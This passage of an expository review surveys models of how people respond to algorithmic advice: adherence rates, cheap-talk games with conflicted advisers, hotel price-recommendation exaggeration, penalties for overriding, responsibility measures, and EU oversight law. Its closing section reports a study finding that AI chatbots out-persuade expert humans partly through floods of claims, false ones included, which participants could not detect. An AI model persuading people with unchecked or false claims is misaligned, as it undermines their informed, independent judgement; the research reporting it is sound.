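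Even then, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, the algorithm learns nothing about adherence when the recommended action is also the usual one. Suppose this happens in half of all steps and the true θ is 0.4. An algorithm that counted every such step as compliance would estimate θ at 0.7 and wrongly recommend the better path. An estimate that starts too low may never be corrected, because the algorithm keeps recommending the usual step and the doctor keeps taking it.

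An optimistic starting point avoids this trap. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that lets θ vary by state and recommendation. It starts by assuming that the person will follow all advice, and lowers its estimates as she refuses. Its early advice may be too ambitious, but her responses provide the evidence needed to correct it. If the person's usual policy and the workings of the environment are known, the number of rounds with clearly inferior advice grows at most in proportion to H²S²A/ε² (ignoring logarithmic factors), where H is the number of steps per round, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the loss above which advice counts as clearly inferior. The guarantee for a comparable general-purpose method has H³ instead of H².

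The optimism relies on the best achievable value never falling as θ rises, which may not hold for a contrarian. If a person with two possible actions always did the opposite of what she was told, her θ would be 0, but a designer who knew this could steer her perfectly.

Chen and colleagues also allow the algorithm to give no advice, partly because people who are doing well may prefer to be left alone. In one version, each piece of advice carries a penalty β (beta), and the algorithm advises only if the expected gain over leaving the person alone for the rest of the round is at least β. In the two-step example with θ = 0.8, advice gains 2.4, so the algorithm would give none if β were 3. This gives some weight to the person's wish to decide without interference, though she can't set β unless the designer lets her.

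### From one number to a distribution

In the coin-toss model, a person who rejects advice does what she would have done anyway. But the advice may also affect what she does when she rejects it. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) replaces θ with the probability P(a | r, x) of each action a given the recommendation r and the context x. The best recommendation is the one with the lowest expected loss under these probabilities. P gives how often each potential decision occurs under r, but not how the same person would have responded to a different recommendation in the same case.

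Ma and colleagues test their method on a simulated driver who is following another car and receives advice on acceleration. In one of their settings, the driver follows the advice 45% of the time. If told to accelerate gently, at 0.5 m/s², she brakes hard 38.5% of the time. If told to hold her speed, she instead accelerates at 1 m/s² 38.5% of the time. Their figures imply the following losses:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Loss if carried out | Expected loss if recommended |
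|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.293 | 1.077 |
| −0.5 | 1.055 | 1.115 |
| 0 | 0.886 | 0.916 |
| 0.5 | 0.820 | 1.023 |
| 1 | 0.892 | 1.051 |

The best action is to accelerate gently, but the best advice is to hold the speed. So the best action can be the wrong advice even when the driver makes only one decision, provided that how people deviate depends on the advice they get. The response patterns are invented, not measured in real drivers.

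Sometimes the designer only needs to know a limit on how often drivers deviate. If that limit is 10% of the time, the losses in this example rule out every recommendation except gentle acceleration, whatever drivers do when they deviate. If it is 20%, three of the five remain possible.

Learning the full distribution requires many records of how people responded, and these records may be sensitive. In the scheme of Ma and colleagues, a trusted server stores the records and adds random noise to each sampled action before passing it to the algorithm. The algorithm knows how the noise is distributed and can correct for it on average. The noise provides *differential privacy*, a limit on how much any single record can affect what the algorithm receives. If one record changes, the probability of any result can rise to at most e^ε times its previous value plus a small allowance, where ε here measures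 the loss of privacy.

Stronger privacy makes the recommendations worse. At the noise level that Ma and colleagues use to show that their method beats advice that ignores compliance, ε is between 13 and 16. At the top of that range the permitted factor is about six million, which gives hardly any protection. At the highest noise level, ε falls to 0.45 and the factor to about 1.6, but the recommendations become much worse. The simulation used 3.2 million records for each recommendation, all from one fixed traffic situation, and assumed that drivers' responses did not change while the records were collected. Because the guarantee covers single records, a driver who contributed many records would have weaker protection.

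### A coin toss is not a reason

A person who deviates from advice with a known probability is no more unpredictable, in the strict sense, than a radioactive atom. She can follow the advice or reject it, but the model includes no reasons of her own for rejecting it.

This omission can reverse the model's conclusions. Take again the manager with 100 applicants whom the algorithm cannot tell apart. When advised to hire everyone, she hires 15 of the 45 people she would otherwise have rejected, so θ is one third. In the adherence model, the value of a decision depends only on the information the algorithm has, so every hire is worth 0.1, whoever chooses the applicants.

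| | Value in the adherence model | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Manager told "hire" each time | 7 | 20 |
| Manager follows all the advice | 10 | 10 |

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that raising a person's adherence is always beneficial. This is true in the model, but in this case full adherence would halve the actual value.

Measuring what the manager achieves alone and using that value, 17.5, in place of 5.5 would not repair the model. The predicted value of the advice would then be 10/3 + (2/3) × 17.5 = 15, which is less than 17.5, implying that the algorithm should give no advice. That would be correct for a manager who changed her mind about a random third of the people she had meant to reject, but this manager changes her mind about two thirds of the good ones and only a sixth of the bad ones. The advice therefore helps her, although it would harm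 the other manager, who has the same θ.

The hiring experiment of McLaughlin and Spiess also counts against the coin-toss model. The decisions in it did not affect one another, so under the model, the Predictive algorithm would have been the better choice at any θ. But subjects did better with the Complementary algorithm.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet answer this kind of criticism by arguing that the algorithm has no access to a person's reasons for deviating, so her deviations look random given the information it has. This is a fair defence of using probabilities to describe *when* she deviates. But deviations that the algorithm can't predict may still be related to the outcome, as the manager's are, and a designer can discover this by comparing outcomes with and without advice, even without knowing her reasons.

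Their extension to a different θ for each state doesn't solve the problem, because private information is by definition missing from the state. They acknowledge that no deviation can improve on the recommended policy if that policy is optimal in their model. For future work, they suggest models in which the person and the algorithm each have only part of the information.

The fuller model of Ma and colleagues has the same gap, because its loss depends only on the action and the recorded context. If a driver brakes because she has seen a child near the road, and the child isn't in the recorded context, the model treats her braking as a mistake and assigns it a high loss.

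*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) gives a different argument for leaving private information out. It studies an algorithm that chooses which recorded facts to show a person, and proves that a policy designed for someone who reasons correctly and has no private information also gives the best guarantee when the designer does not know what private information she may have. This is because extra information cannot hurt someone who uses it well, so the worst case is that she has none. The argument does not cover a manager who misreads her interviews. It also protects only against the worst case, and a policy designed for that case can perform poorly when people do know something useful, as the subjects in the hiring experiment did.

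## What if the decision maker and the designer want different things?

The adherence models treat refusal as random, but a person may also refuse advice because she doubts the motives behind it. If a drug company supplies a program that recommends doses of its own drug, a doctor who knows this has reason to question the doses. Game theorists model her as a player with her own aims who interprets a message by considering what its sender stands to gain.

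The standard model of this situation is *cheap talk*, a game introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). One player knows the state of the world and sends a message, and the other then takes an action that affects them both. The message isn't binding, can't be verified and has no direct effect on either player's payoff.

In the dosing example, let m be the best dose for a patient, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The program can work out m exactly, while the doctor knows only the range. If she gives the dose y, her loss is (y − m)² and the company's loss is (y − m − b)², where b measures the conflict between their aims. With b = 0.05, the company always prefers a dose 0.05 above m.

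If the doctor believed every number she saw, the company would have the program add 0.05. She would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the company would add 0.10, and so on. Exact numbers therefore can't remain credible. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the message reveals only which of a limited number of intervals contains m. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem itself is correct.

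### Working out the intervals

Call the cut points between the intervals a₁, a₂ and so on, with a₀ = 0 and a_N = 1. A doctor who learns only that m lies in a certain interval does best to give the dose at its midpoint. At a cut point, the company must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise it would misreport patients just to one side. Its preferred dose there, aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

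aᵢ + b = ½ [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The lengths of all N intervals must add up to 1, which means that

N a₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since a₁ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three intervals. With three, a₁ = 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and the second cut point is at 0.133 + 0.333, or about 0.467.

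In effect, the program can report "low", "medium" or "high", and the doctor responds with doses of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. For a patient at the upper cut point, the company would like a dose of 0.517, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73. The "low" interval is the narrowest because a company that favours high doses has little reason to report "low" when it isn't true.

The table shows what happens as the conflict grows, assuming the most informative equilibrium. Less informative equilibria also exist. In one, the doctor ignores every message, so the company has no reason to make any of them informative.

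| Conflict b | Most intervals possible | Doctor's average loss if she decides | Doctor's average loss if the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible. The advice then carries no information, and the doctor gives everyone a dose of 0.5.

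The last column shows that, for all but the largest conflict in the table, the doctor would do better to hand the decision to the company, which would give a dose of m + b and leave her with a loss of only b². Her freedom to correct the dose stops the company from revealing m. This result assumes that the program has all the information she has about the patient. A doctor with private information would lose more by giving up the decision.

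### Algorithms as interested advisers

Xu and Dean apply the interval result to algorithmic advice. In this part of their analysis, the algorithm has access to the true state of a case, while the judge sees only a few features, which affect how lenient he wants to be. For example, a loan officer might think that women should get more loans. The conflict b can therefore differ from group to group, and both sides know its size.

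If a judge responds to advice in a fixed and known way, the designer can steer him towards the designer's own aims, but a judge who notices this can change his response. Xu and Dean first let the two sides adjust in turn. The designer makes the recommendations harsher to offset the judge's leniency, and the judge discounts them more heavily each time. In the limit, the algorithm gives almost everyone a score of zero, and the judge makes the most favourable decision for anyone who scores above zero. The advice then contains almost no information, and the designer can no longer use it to control the judge's decisions.

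When both sides choose at the same time, the algorithm reveals only an interval, and under extreme disagreement it reveals nothing. In Xu and Dean's main example, the two sides agree about the clearest cases, at the ends of the scale, so the result applies to the cases in between. Xu and Dean see this as a limit on "accountability laundering", in which judges answer for decisions that a designer has secretly shaped. The limit protects only judges who realise what is happening, and they leave open how a judge would find out.

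Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), in *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, use the same kind of model and recommend keeping predictions separate from policy preferences, as a calibrated forecast like the traveller's does. Changing a prediction to express a policy preference removes information from it and can lead people to ignore it. They also argue that this kind of nudging has clear limits when a social problem comes from what decision makers want rather than what they know.

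### Hotel managers and the cost of changing a price

The decision maker and the designer can be in conflict even when they want the same result, if only one of them has to do the work. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that received price recommendations from an outside company. Both the company and the managers wanted higher profits. But the hotels were small and mostly family-run, and their managers had many other things to do, while revising a price took the algorithm no effort.

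The data cover about 14 months and almost six million daily observations of room prices. Garcia and colleagues focused on the roughly two million where the manager's previous price had matched the recommendation. Recommendations changed about once a week, but managers changed a price only about every 35 days. When they did, 84% of their new prices matched the recommendation exactly, rising to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. When they set a price of their own, it moved by only about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation.

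In the model of Garcia and colleagues, the best price change is the sum of three parts, x + y + z. The algorithm has access to x. The manager sees the recommendation and can either leave the price alone, which takes no effort, or make the mental effort to learn y. If she learns y, she can then copy the recommendation or make a further effort to learn z and set whatever price she likes. The designer cares about the hotel's profit but not about the manager's effort, and so wants her to act more often than she does.

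This gives the designer a reason to exaggerate, because a busy manager is more likely to look into a large change than a small one. The recommended change is x/λ, so a λ below 1 means exaggeration. The designer can't exaggerate too much, because managers usually copy the recommendation, and copying an exaggerated change produces a wrong price. In equilibrium, the gain from prompting more updates balances the harm from these errors.

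Garcia and colleagues estimate λ at 0.83 for the hotels taken together, so if the algorithm's information justified a 10% rise, it would recommend about 12%. The estimates for individual hotels run from 0.93 to 0.60, which means the algorithm exaggerates changes by about 8% to 67%. The figure of 0.72 alone would suggest that it overstates changes by 39%. In the model, part of that apparent overstatement comes from selection, because managers take the trouble to set their own price mainly when what they know contradicts the recommendation.

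The estimate is indirect because the researchers had no access to the algorithm and no record of what the best price would have been. They inferred the exaggeration from the managers' behaviour, assuming that managers judge its size correctly. If managers wrongly suspected exaggeration, the data could look much the same. The study is therefore better evidence that managers discount the recommendations than that the algorithm exaggerates. The data also don't show the intervals of the standard cheap-talk game, because prices rise smoothly with recommendations. Garcia and colleagues built this smooth relationship into their model by allowing only exaggeration by a constant factor.

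They also used the model to estimate what would happen if the algorithm set the prices itself. Compared with never changing a price, the existing arrangement removes only 1% to 3% of the losses from wrong prices. Full delegation would remove between 4% and 36%, depending on the hotel, mostly because prices would change more often. By these estimates, the managers could work out the right price more accurately than the algorithm, but they seldom have time to do so. If setting prices took them little enough time and effort, delegation would be the worse choice.

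### When keeping some discretion brings better information

So far the decision maker has received information from an adviser. She may also need information from the people she decides about. How much they reveal can depend on whether she is free to depart from a rule. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) asks whether such a decision maker should bind herself fully to a rule. In one reading of his model, an algorithm applies the rule in a fraction χ (chi) of cases, and a person decides the rest as she thinks best.

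Suppose a lender sets a credit limit between 0 and 1. The right limit is 1 for a safe applicant and 0 for a risky one. Applicants know which they are, but all want the highest limit they can get. One of Iakovlev's main assumptions is that what the informed party wants does not depend on the truth.

He judges each arrangement by its guarantee, the decision maker's payoff in the worst equilibrium. Full discretion guarantees her only what she could get without asking, because cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. A fully binding rule guarantees no more, because every applicant would give whichever answer led to a better result, and if all answers were equally good, applicants would have no reason to answer truthfully.

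A mixture can work where both extremes fail. Let the rule give a limit of 1 to applicants who say "safe" and 0 to those who say "risky", and let it apply half the time. In the other half, a loan officer decides freely. If some applicants give each answer, the two answers must be equally attractive, so

½ × 0 + ½ × (officer's limit for "risky") = ½ × 1 + ½ × (officer's limit for "safe").

The only solution is for the officer to give 1 to applicants who say "risky" and 0 to those who say "safe". She will do this only if she is certain that the safe applicants say "risky" and the risky ones say "safe". She can then infer each applicant's type from the answer, even though every answer is false.

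The rule that draws out this information now gets every case wrong. If half the applicants are safe and losses are squared errors, the average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.25 from giving everyone a limit of 0.5 without asking. Iakovlev's remedy is to apply the rule more often and set closer limits for the two answers. In this example, the limits need to differ by (1 − χ)/χ, which is 0.11 if the rule decides 90% of cases and about 0.01 if it decides 99%.

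A rule that treats both answers almost alike can still make use of them if it offers options that applicants value equally but the decision maker does not. In one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor scores a risk-averse bank, which values a score of a at √a. The bank values a one-in-three chance of a perfect score, with zero otherwise, as much as a certain score of 1/9. The gamble has a higher average score, so the auditor would rather give it to a good bank and the certain score to a bad one.

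Under further technical conditions, Iakovlev proves that the best guarantee requires only a yes-or-no question, however many types of applicant there are. If there are two types, and only one way of answering moves the free decision maker's choices as far apart as possible, the guarantee equals the best result a fully binding rule could achieve. With more types, it is usually lower. In a numerical example with three types of insurance applicant, the insurer gets about 0.21 without communication, is guaranteed about 0.23 under partial commitment, and gets about 0.27 under a fully binding rule if everyone tells the truth.

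But these guarantees don't cover equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer. An obvious one in the lending example is for every applicant to say "safe". Nobody would gain by switching to "risky", because the rule would then give them nothing and the officer could at most make up the difference. Iakovlev acknowledges that his mechanisms can't eliminate such equilibria, and cites experimental evidence that people tend to avoid them. This evidence is weak support for a scheme in which safe applicants have to call themselves risky and trust the officer to understand.

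The more durable part of the argument is that discretion affects even the cases the algorithm decides. The fraction χ resembles the adherence level θ, since both give the probability that the algorithm's choice stands. In the adherence models, the cases where it doesn't stand are lost opportunities. In Iakovlev's model, the prospect of facing an officer who thinks about what an answer means also changes the answers given in the cases the algorithm decides. This effect would disappear if the officer applied the rule to every case that reached her.

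### When strategic models fit

Strategic models, unlike the coin toss, give the decision maker a reason to deviate. They also explain why she may respond differently to the same message under different rules, which the potential-decision model could only allow for by adding a subscript. In the basic cheap-talk game, though, her reason comes entirely from her aims and her beliefs about the adviser. She has no knowledge of the case to weigh against the advice. The hotel model allows for such knowledge, because the manager can learn y and z.

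The models also assume that the decision maker knows how far the adviser's aims differ from her own. This is plausible for a hotel manager who has used the same system for years, but less so for a doctor who doesn't know who chose her program's goal. If she overestimates the conflict, she will discount good advice, and if she fails to notice it, the adviser has no reason to report only intervals.

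Cheap talk also assumes that the designer can't make a binding promise. In the dosing example with b = 0.05, the company's average loss is about 0.018 under the three-interval equilibrium, but it would be 0.0025 if the program reported m exactly and the doctor believed it. So the company would gain from proving that the program reports m exactly, for instance by letting outsiders inspect it and giving up the power to change it unnoticed. A human adviser can't easily offer such proof. The intervals describe a fixed, published formula less well than they describe software that its owner can quietly adjust.

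When advice is repeated, behaviour may never settle into an equilibrium. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the adviser with a program that learns by trial and error which messages bring it the highest payoff. A rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts could work this way. The decision maker always knows the program's current messaging policy and responds to it as well as possible, without trying to influence what it learns.

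When the aims conflict, Calvano and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists. In their simulations, the program sends the same message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it keeps drifting towards the message that used to mean a slightly higher state. A decision maker who keeps track of this drift can still read the messages, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium of the original game. With shared aims, learning leads to highly informative advice, but the advice may not be fully honest. The program has to experiment with its messages, so the decision maker treats each one with some caution.

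Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated the same game with learning programs on both sides and got a result much closer to the original theory. Play converged to an equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the conflict grew. One difference is that the decision maker in Calvano and colleagues' study understands each change in the program's policy at once, whereas a learning receiver has to discover it from experience. A host who looks at suggested prices once a month would probably adapt even more slowly, and might still judge this month's inflated recommendations by last month's standard.

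## When is a formal right to deviate a real one?

A judge who may overrule every recommendation can still be reluctant to do so. In McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 model, the judge has *recommendation-dependent* preferences, meaning that a mistake hurts her more when she made it against the advice than when she made it following the advice, while the designer regards the two as equally bad.

### The price of being wrong

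Suppose that the judge gives equal weight to detaining someone harmless and to releasing someone who goes on to offend. If she puts a defendant's risk of offending at p, releasing him has an expected loss of p and detaining him an expected loss of 1 − p, so she detains when p is above 1/2. Now let an error made against a "detain" recommendation count double. After such a recommendation, releasing him has an expected loss of 2p, and she detains when

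2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3.

She therefore keeps a defendant in jail when she puts his risk at 40%, although she thinks he is probably harmless. Her estimate already takes the advice into account. She decides against her own view whenever that estimate is between 1/3 and 1/2.

Institutions can impose the penalty. A doctor who faces a malpractice claim has to show that she followed accepted practice, and a manager can defend a bad hire more easily if the algorithm favoured the applicant. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that such penalties are often lopsided. Nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released, so a wrongful detention seldom attracts scrutiny and the pressure is mostly towards caution.

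The penalty can also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the judge measures gains and losses relative to the recommendation, and losses weigh twice as much as gains, an error she makes by deviating counts double. Her threshold is then 1/3 after "detain" and 2/3 after "release". If she puts the risk between those figures, she follows the recommendation, whichever it is.

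An employer might instead make every deviation burdensome, whether right or wrong, by requiring a written justification. A judge who dreads the paperwork more than she minds a wrongful detention will then follow a recommendation to detain a defendant she is certain is harmless, whereas a judge who fears only mistakes would overrule it.

McLaughlin and Spiess's paper is theoretical. They cite a study by Albright that found recommendations changed how judges weigh risks in bail decisions, as the model would predict. They also note that if the judge's aims already differ from the designer's, the penalty may improve results by the designer's standard.

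### When silence is better than advice

A penalty for deviating can make advice worse than no advice. Imagine, with invented numbers, 100 defendants whom the algorithm cannot tell apart. After a hearing, the judge puts the risk of offending at 40% for half of them and 90% for the rest, and her estimates are right on average. Without the algorithm, she releases the first group and detains the second, making 20 + 5 = 25 mistakes. The algorithm recommends detaining all 100, because 65 of them would offend. The recommendation gives her no new information, but the penalty lowers her threshold for detention to 1/3, so she detains everyone and makes 35 mistakes.

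McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations every recommendation rule does worse than giving no recommendations. They propose letting the algorithm withhold its recommendation in some cases, and they assume that the penalty then disappears. With this option, the designer can always do at least as well as the person alone and as the algorithm alone. Withholding every recommendation gives the same result as the person deciding alone. Recommending the algorithm's best decision in every case does no worse than automation, because a person who fears making mistakes against the advice deviates only when they have strong evidence.

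One of their examples shows how much silence can add. The judge and the algorithm each have one number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If both errors are equally bad and the designer chooses the best cut-offs, the shares of wrong decisions work out as follows:

| What the judge receives | No penalty | Error against "detain" counts double | Judge never risks an error against "detain" |
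|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| "Release" or "detain" | 12.5% | 13.2% | 16.7% |
| "Release", "detain" or no recommendation | 8.3% | 8.6% | 10.0% |

Adding silence as a third option reduces error by 4.2 percentage points with no penalty, 4.5 points with a doubled penalty and 6.7 points with the extreme penalty. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on fear of a penalty. Silence helps mainly because it serves as a third message, from which the judge can infer that the algorithm's evidence is middling.

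Matters are different when the judge receives a risk score, because she may read any score above 50% as a recommendation to detain, even if nobody has called it one. In a second example from McLaughlin and Spiess, with the doubled penalty, she releases 52% of defendants who score 49% but only about 15% of those who score 51%, compared with 48% of the latter without the penalty. Withholding scores close to 50% takes information away from her but also removes this sudden drop, and her decisions improve if the band of withheld scores is narrow enough. If she faced no penalty, withholding scores could only do harm. The improvement also depends on her understanding what a missing score means, and only experiments on withheld advice can establish whether judges do.

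### How much of the outcome depends on the person?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's influence. They start from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the final decision Z takes each possible value with probability p, its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p.

This is 1 for a yes-or-no decision that could equally well go either way, and 0 for a decision that is certain. The person's share of responsibility is

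Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z),

where the numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the automation has registered, concluded and recommended. A score of 0 means that the automation's side settles the decision, and a score of 1 means that the decision is independent of it.

The measure depends on the penalty for deviating. In the example with two numbers, if the algorithm recommends detention whenever its own number is above 1/2, the judge scores 0.81 without a penalty and 0.73 when errors made by going against a "detain" recommendation count double.

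But consider a person who knows nothing about the cases and reverses 10% of the recommendations at random. If the algorithm recommends "yes" and "no" equally often, the final decisions are also evenly split, so H(Z) = 1. Someone who knows the recommendation is still unsure whether she will reverse it, and that uncertainty is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

The decision maker gets credit for almost half of the outcome. The table compares her with other people who receive the same recommendations, assuming that overrides fall equally on "yes" and "no" and that the algorithm's data do not predict the overrides.

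| How the person responds | Recommendations overridden | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows everything without looking | 0% | 0 |
| Checks everything and agrees | 0% | 0 |
| Reverses 10% at random | 10% | 0.47 |
| Reverses 10%, all of them wrong | 10% | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin for each decision | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 |

Random deviation counts as influence in a causal sense, since a defendant who goes free because of a coin toss is as free as one whose judge had a reason. Douer and Meyer set out to measure causal responsibility, and their model attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the person because it allows for no noise elsewhere in the system. But an employer could replace the random reverser with a random number generator and get the same pattern of decisions, so her 0.47 can't measure judgement or whether she acts on her own grounds.

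The main application avoids this problem by assuming a rational person, who deviates only when her own information or aims give her a reason. She works with a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless lookalikes, and she has the final word on whether to fire. Her score falls below 0.2 if the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two apart, and is close to 0 if it is more than three times as good. These figures assume that she and the system's designers agree on how bad each error is. If they disagree greatly about this, her score can rise to between 0.4 and 0.5 even with a system three times as good.

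Nothing prevents this person from overruling the system. She seldom does because following it is usually the best use of what she knows, so a low score doesn't prove that her right to deviate is merely formal. But it is a reason to be cautious about blaming her. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator may carry full legal responsibility for outcomes she hardly influenced.

In a later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) add two measures for a single past decision. The first compares the probabilities the person should have assigned, given everything she knew, with those she would have reached from the system's information alone and from her own information alone. The random reverser has no information of her own, so she scores 0. A manager scores 1/2 if her own notes and the algorithm's data would each have led to the same probabilities,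 even if she overrides nothing.

The other measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was. It divides e^U for that action by e^U for the best one, where U is expected utility. If the random reverser releases a defendant with an 80% risk, the expected losses are 0.8 for releasing him and 0.2 for detaining him, and her score is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. If each error counts as 5 instead of 1, the score drops to 0.05, so it depends heavily on the scale chosen for the losses. Still, the two measures together distinguish a reasoned deviation from a random one, which the original score does not. To use them, an investigator has to reconstruct what the person knew and how bad each error was.

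### What can the person's answer change?

A person's influence also depends on where in the program she can step in. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify ways of involving a person using computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve. They model the setup as an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (here, the person) and continue with the answer.

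A question counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. A program that asks a doctor's opinion and then prints the same diagnosis whatever she says has made no real query. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. Two of them correspond to *reductions*, which are ways of solving one problem using answers to another.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Counterpart in the theory | Example: planning a route |
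|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish or stop it | A function that does not depend on the person | Accept or reject a single route |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, which settles the result | Many-one reduction | Choose one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | Work out times, stops and priorities together with the program |

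Trivial monitoring gives the person the most nominal role, since she cannot replace the program's result with another. An arrangement may also appear to involve her more than it does, because the program ignores her answers. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to detect, because doing so requires analysing the whole program closely.

Chiodo and colleagues' definition does not count stopping the program as an outcome. This makes sense for a route planner, which produces nothing useful if the driver stops it, but less sense where doing nothing is one of the options. For example, a person who can only block a program's release orders can still keep people in jail. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call the power to stop a program a crucial safety role.

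A judge who receives a recommendation and can then decide either way is an example of endpoint action. This is true even if she faces a heavy penalty for deviating, because a different decision would still change the result. The classification therefore depends on which options are open to her, regardless of the penalty for using them or her reasons for doing so.

It also leaves out time and human limits. A program that asks twenty yes-or-no questions could in theory instead offer a single list of 2²⁰ options, about a million, and let the person choose at the end. Choosing from that list would be an endpoint action with the same possible results, but nobody could use it.

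Chiodo and colleagues describe a fatal case in which the human supervisor had almost no time to act on a warning. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before, which is about as fast as a person can react. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes, and people are likely to become inattentive when they supervise for a long time with nothing to do. Criminal and civil liability fell on the employee.

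Chiodo and colleagues recommend more involved interaction, because each real query reveals something about what the program is doing and lets the person correct it earlier. They concede that a long exchange makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. It can also tire people or hide a lack of real engagement. Their case for more queries is theoretical, and a judge might well prefer one question she has time to consider over ten she answers by reflex.

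### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes the ability to deviate a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also covers their ability to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

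These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

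Article 14 leaves the decision maker's options open, and its provisions on understanding the system help her decide on her own grounds. It does not mention the penalties she may face for deviating. A hospital could give its doctors an override button and then investigate only the mistakes they made after pressing it. The doctors would have the power that the article describes, but they would also have the same incentive to follow the recommendation as McLaughlin and Spiess's reluctant judge.

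Chiodo and colleagues argue that the word "effectively" rules out trivial monitoring, but that the law does not specify which arrangement should replace it. They find a similar gap in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Companies can avoid the restriction by adding meaningful human oversight, and current guidance treats a human decision at the end as enough. A case about credit scores from the company SCHUFA shows that this may not be enough. As Chiodo and colleagues read the case, a person formally made the final decision, but the court treated the arrangement as if that person had only been monitoring.

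### Can an adviser talk the decision maker round?

A decision maker may be free to choose any option without penalty, yet lose confidence in her own judgement. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that a system can redirect a person's attention and confidence while she remains responsible for the final decision. This matters more when the adviser is a chatbot that can argue for its recommendation.

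*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive such systems are. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems were told to persuade by providing information. The table gives the effects in points, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

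| Human persuaders | Their own effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the remaining experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence.

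The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

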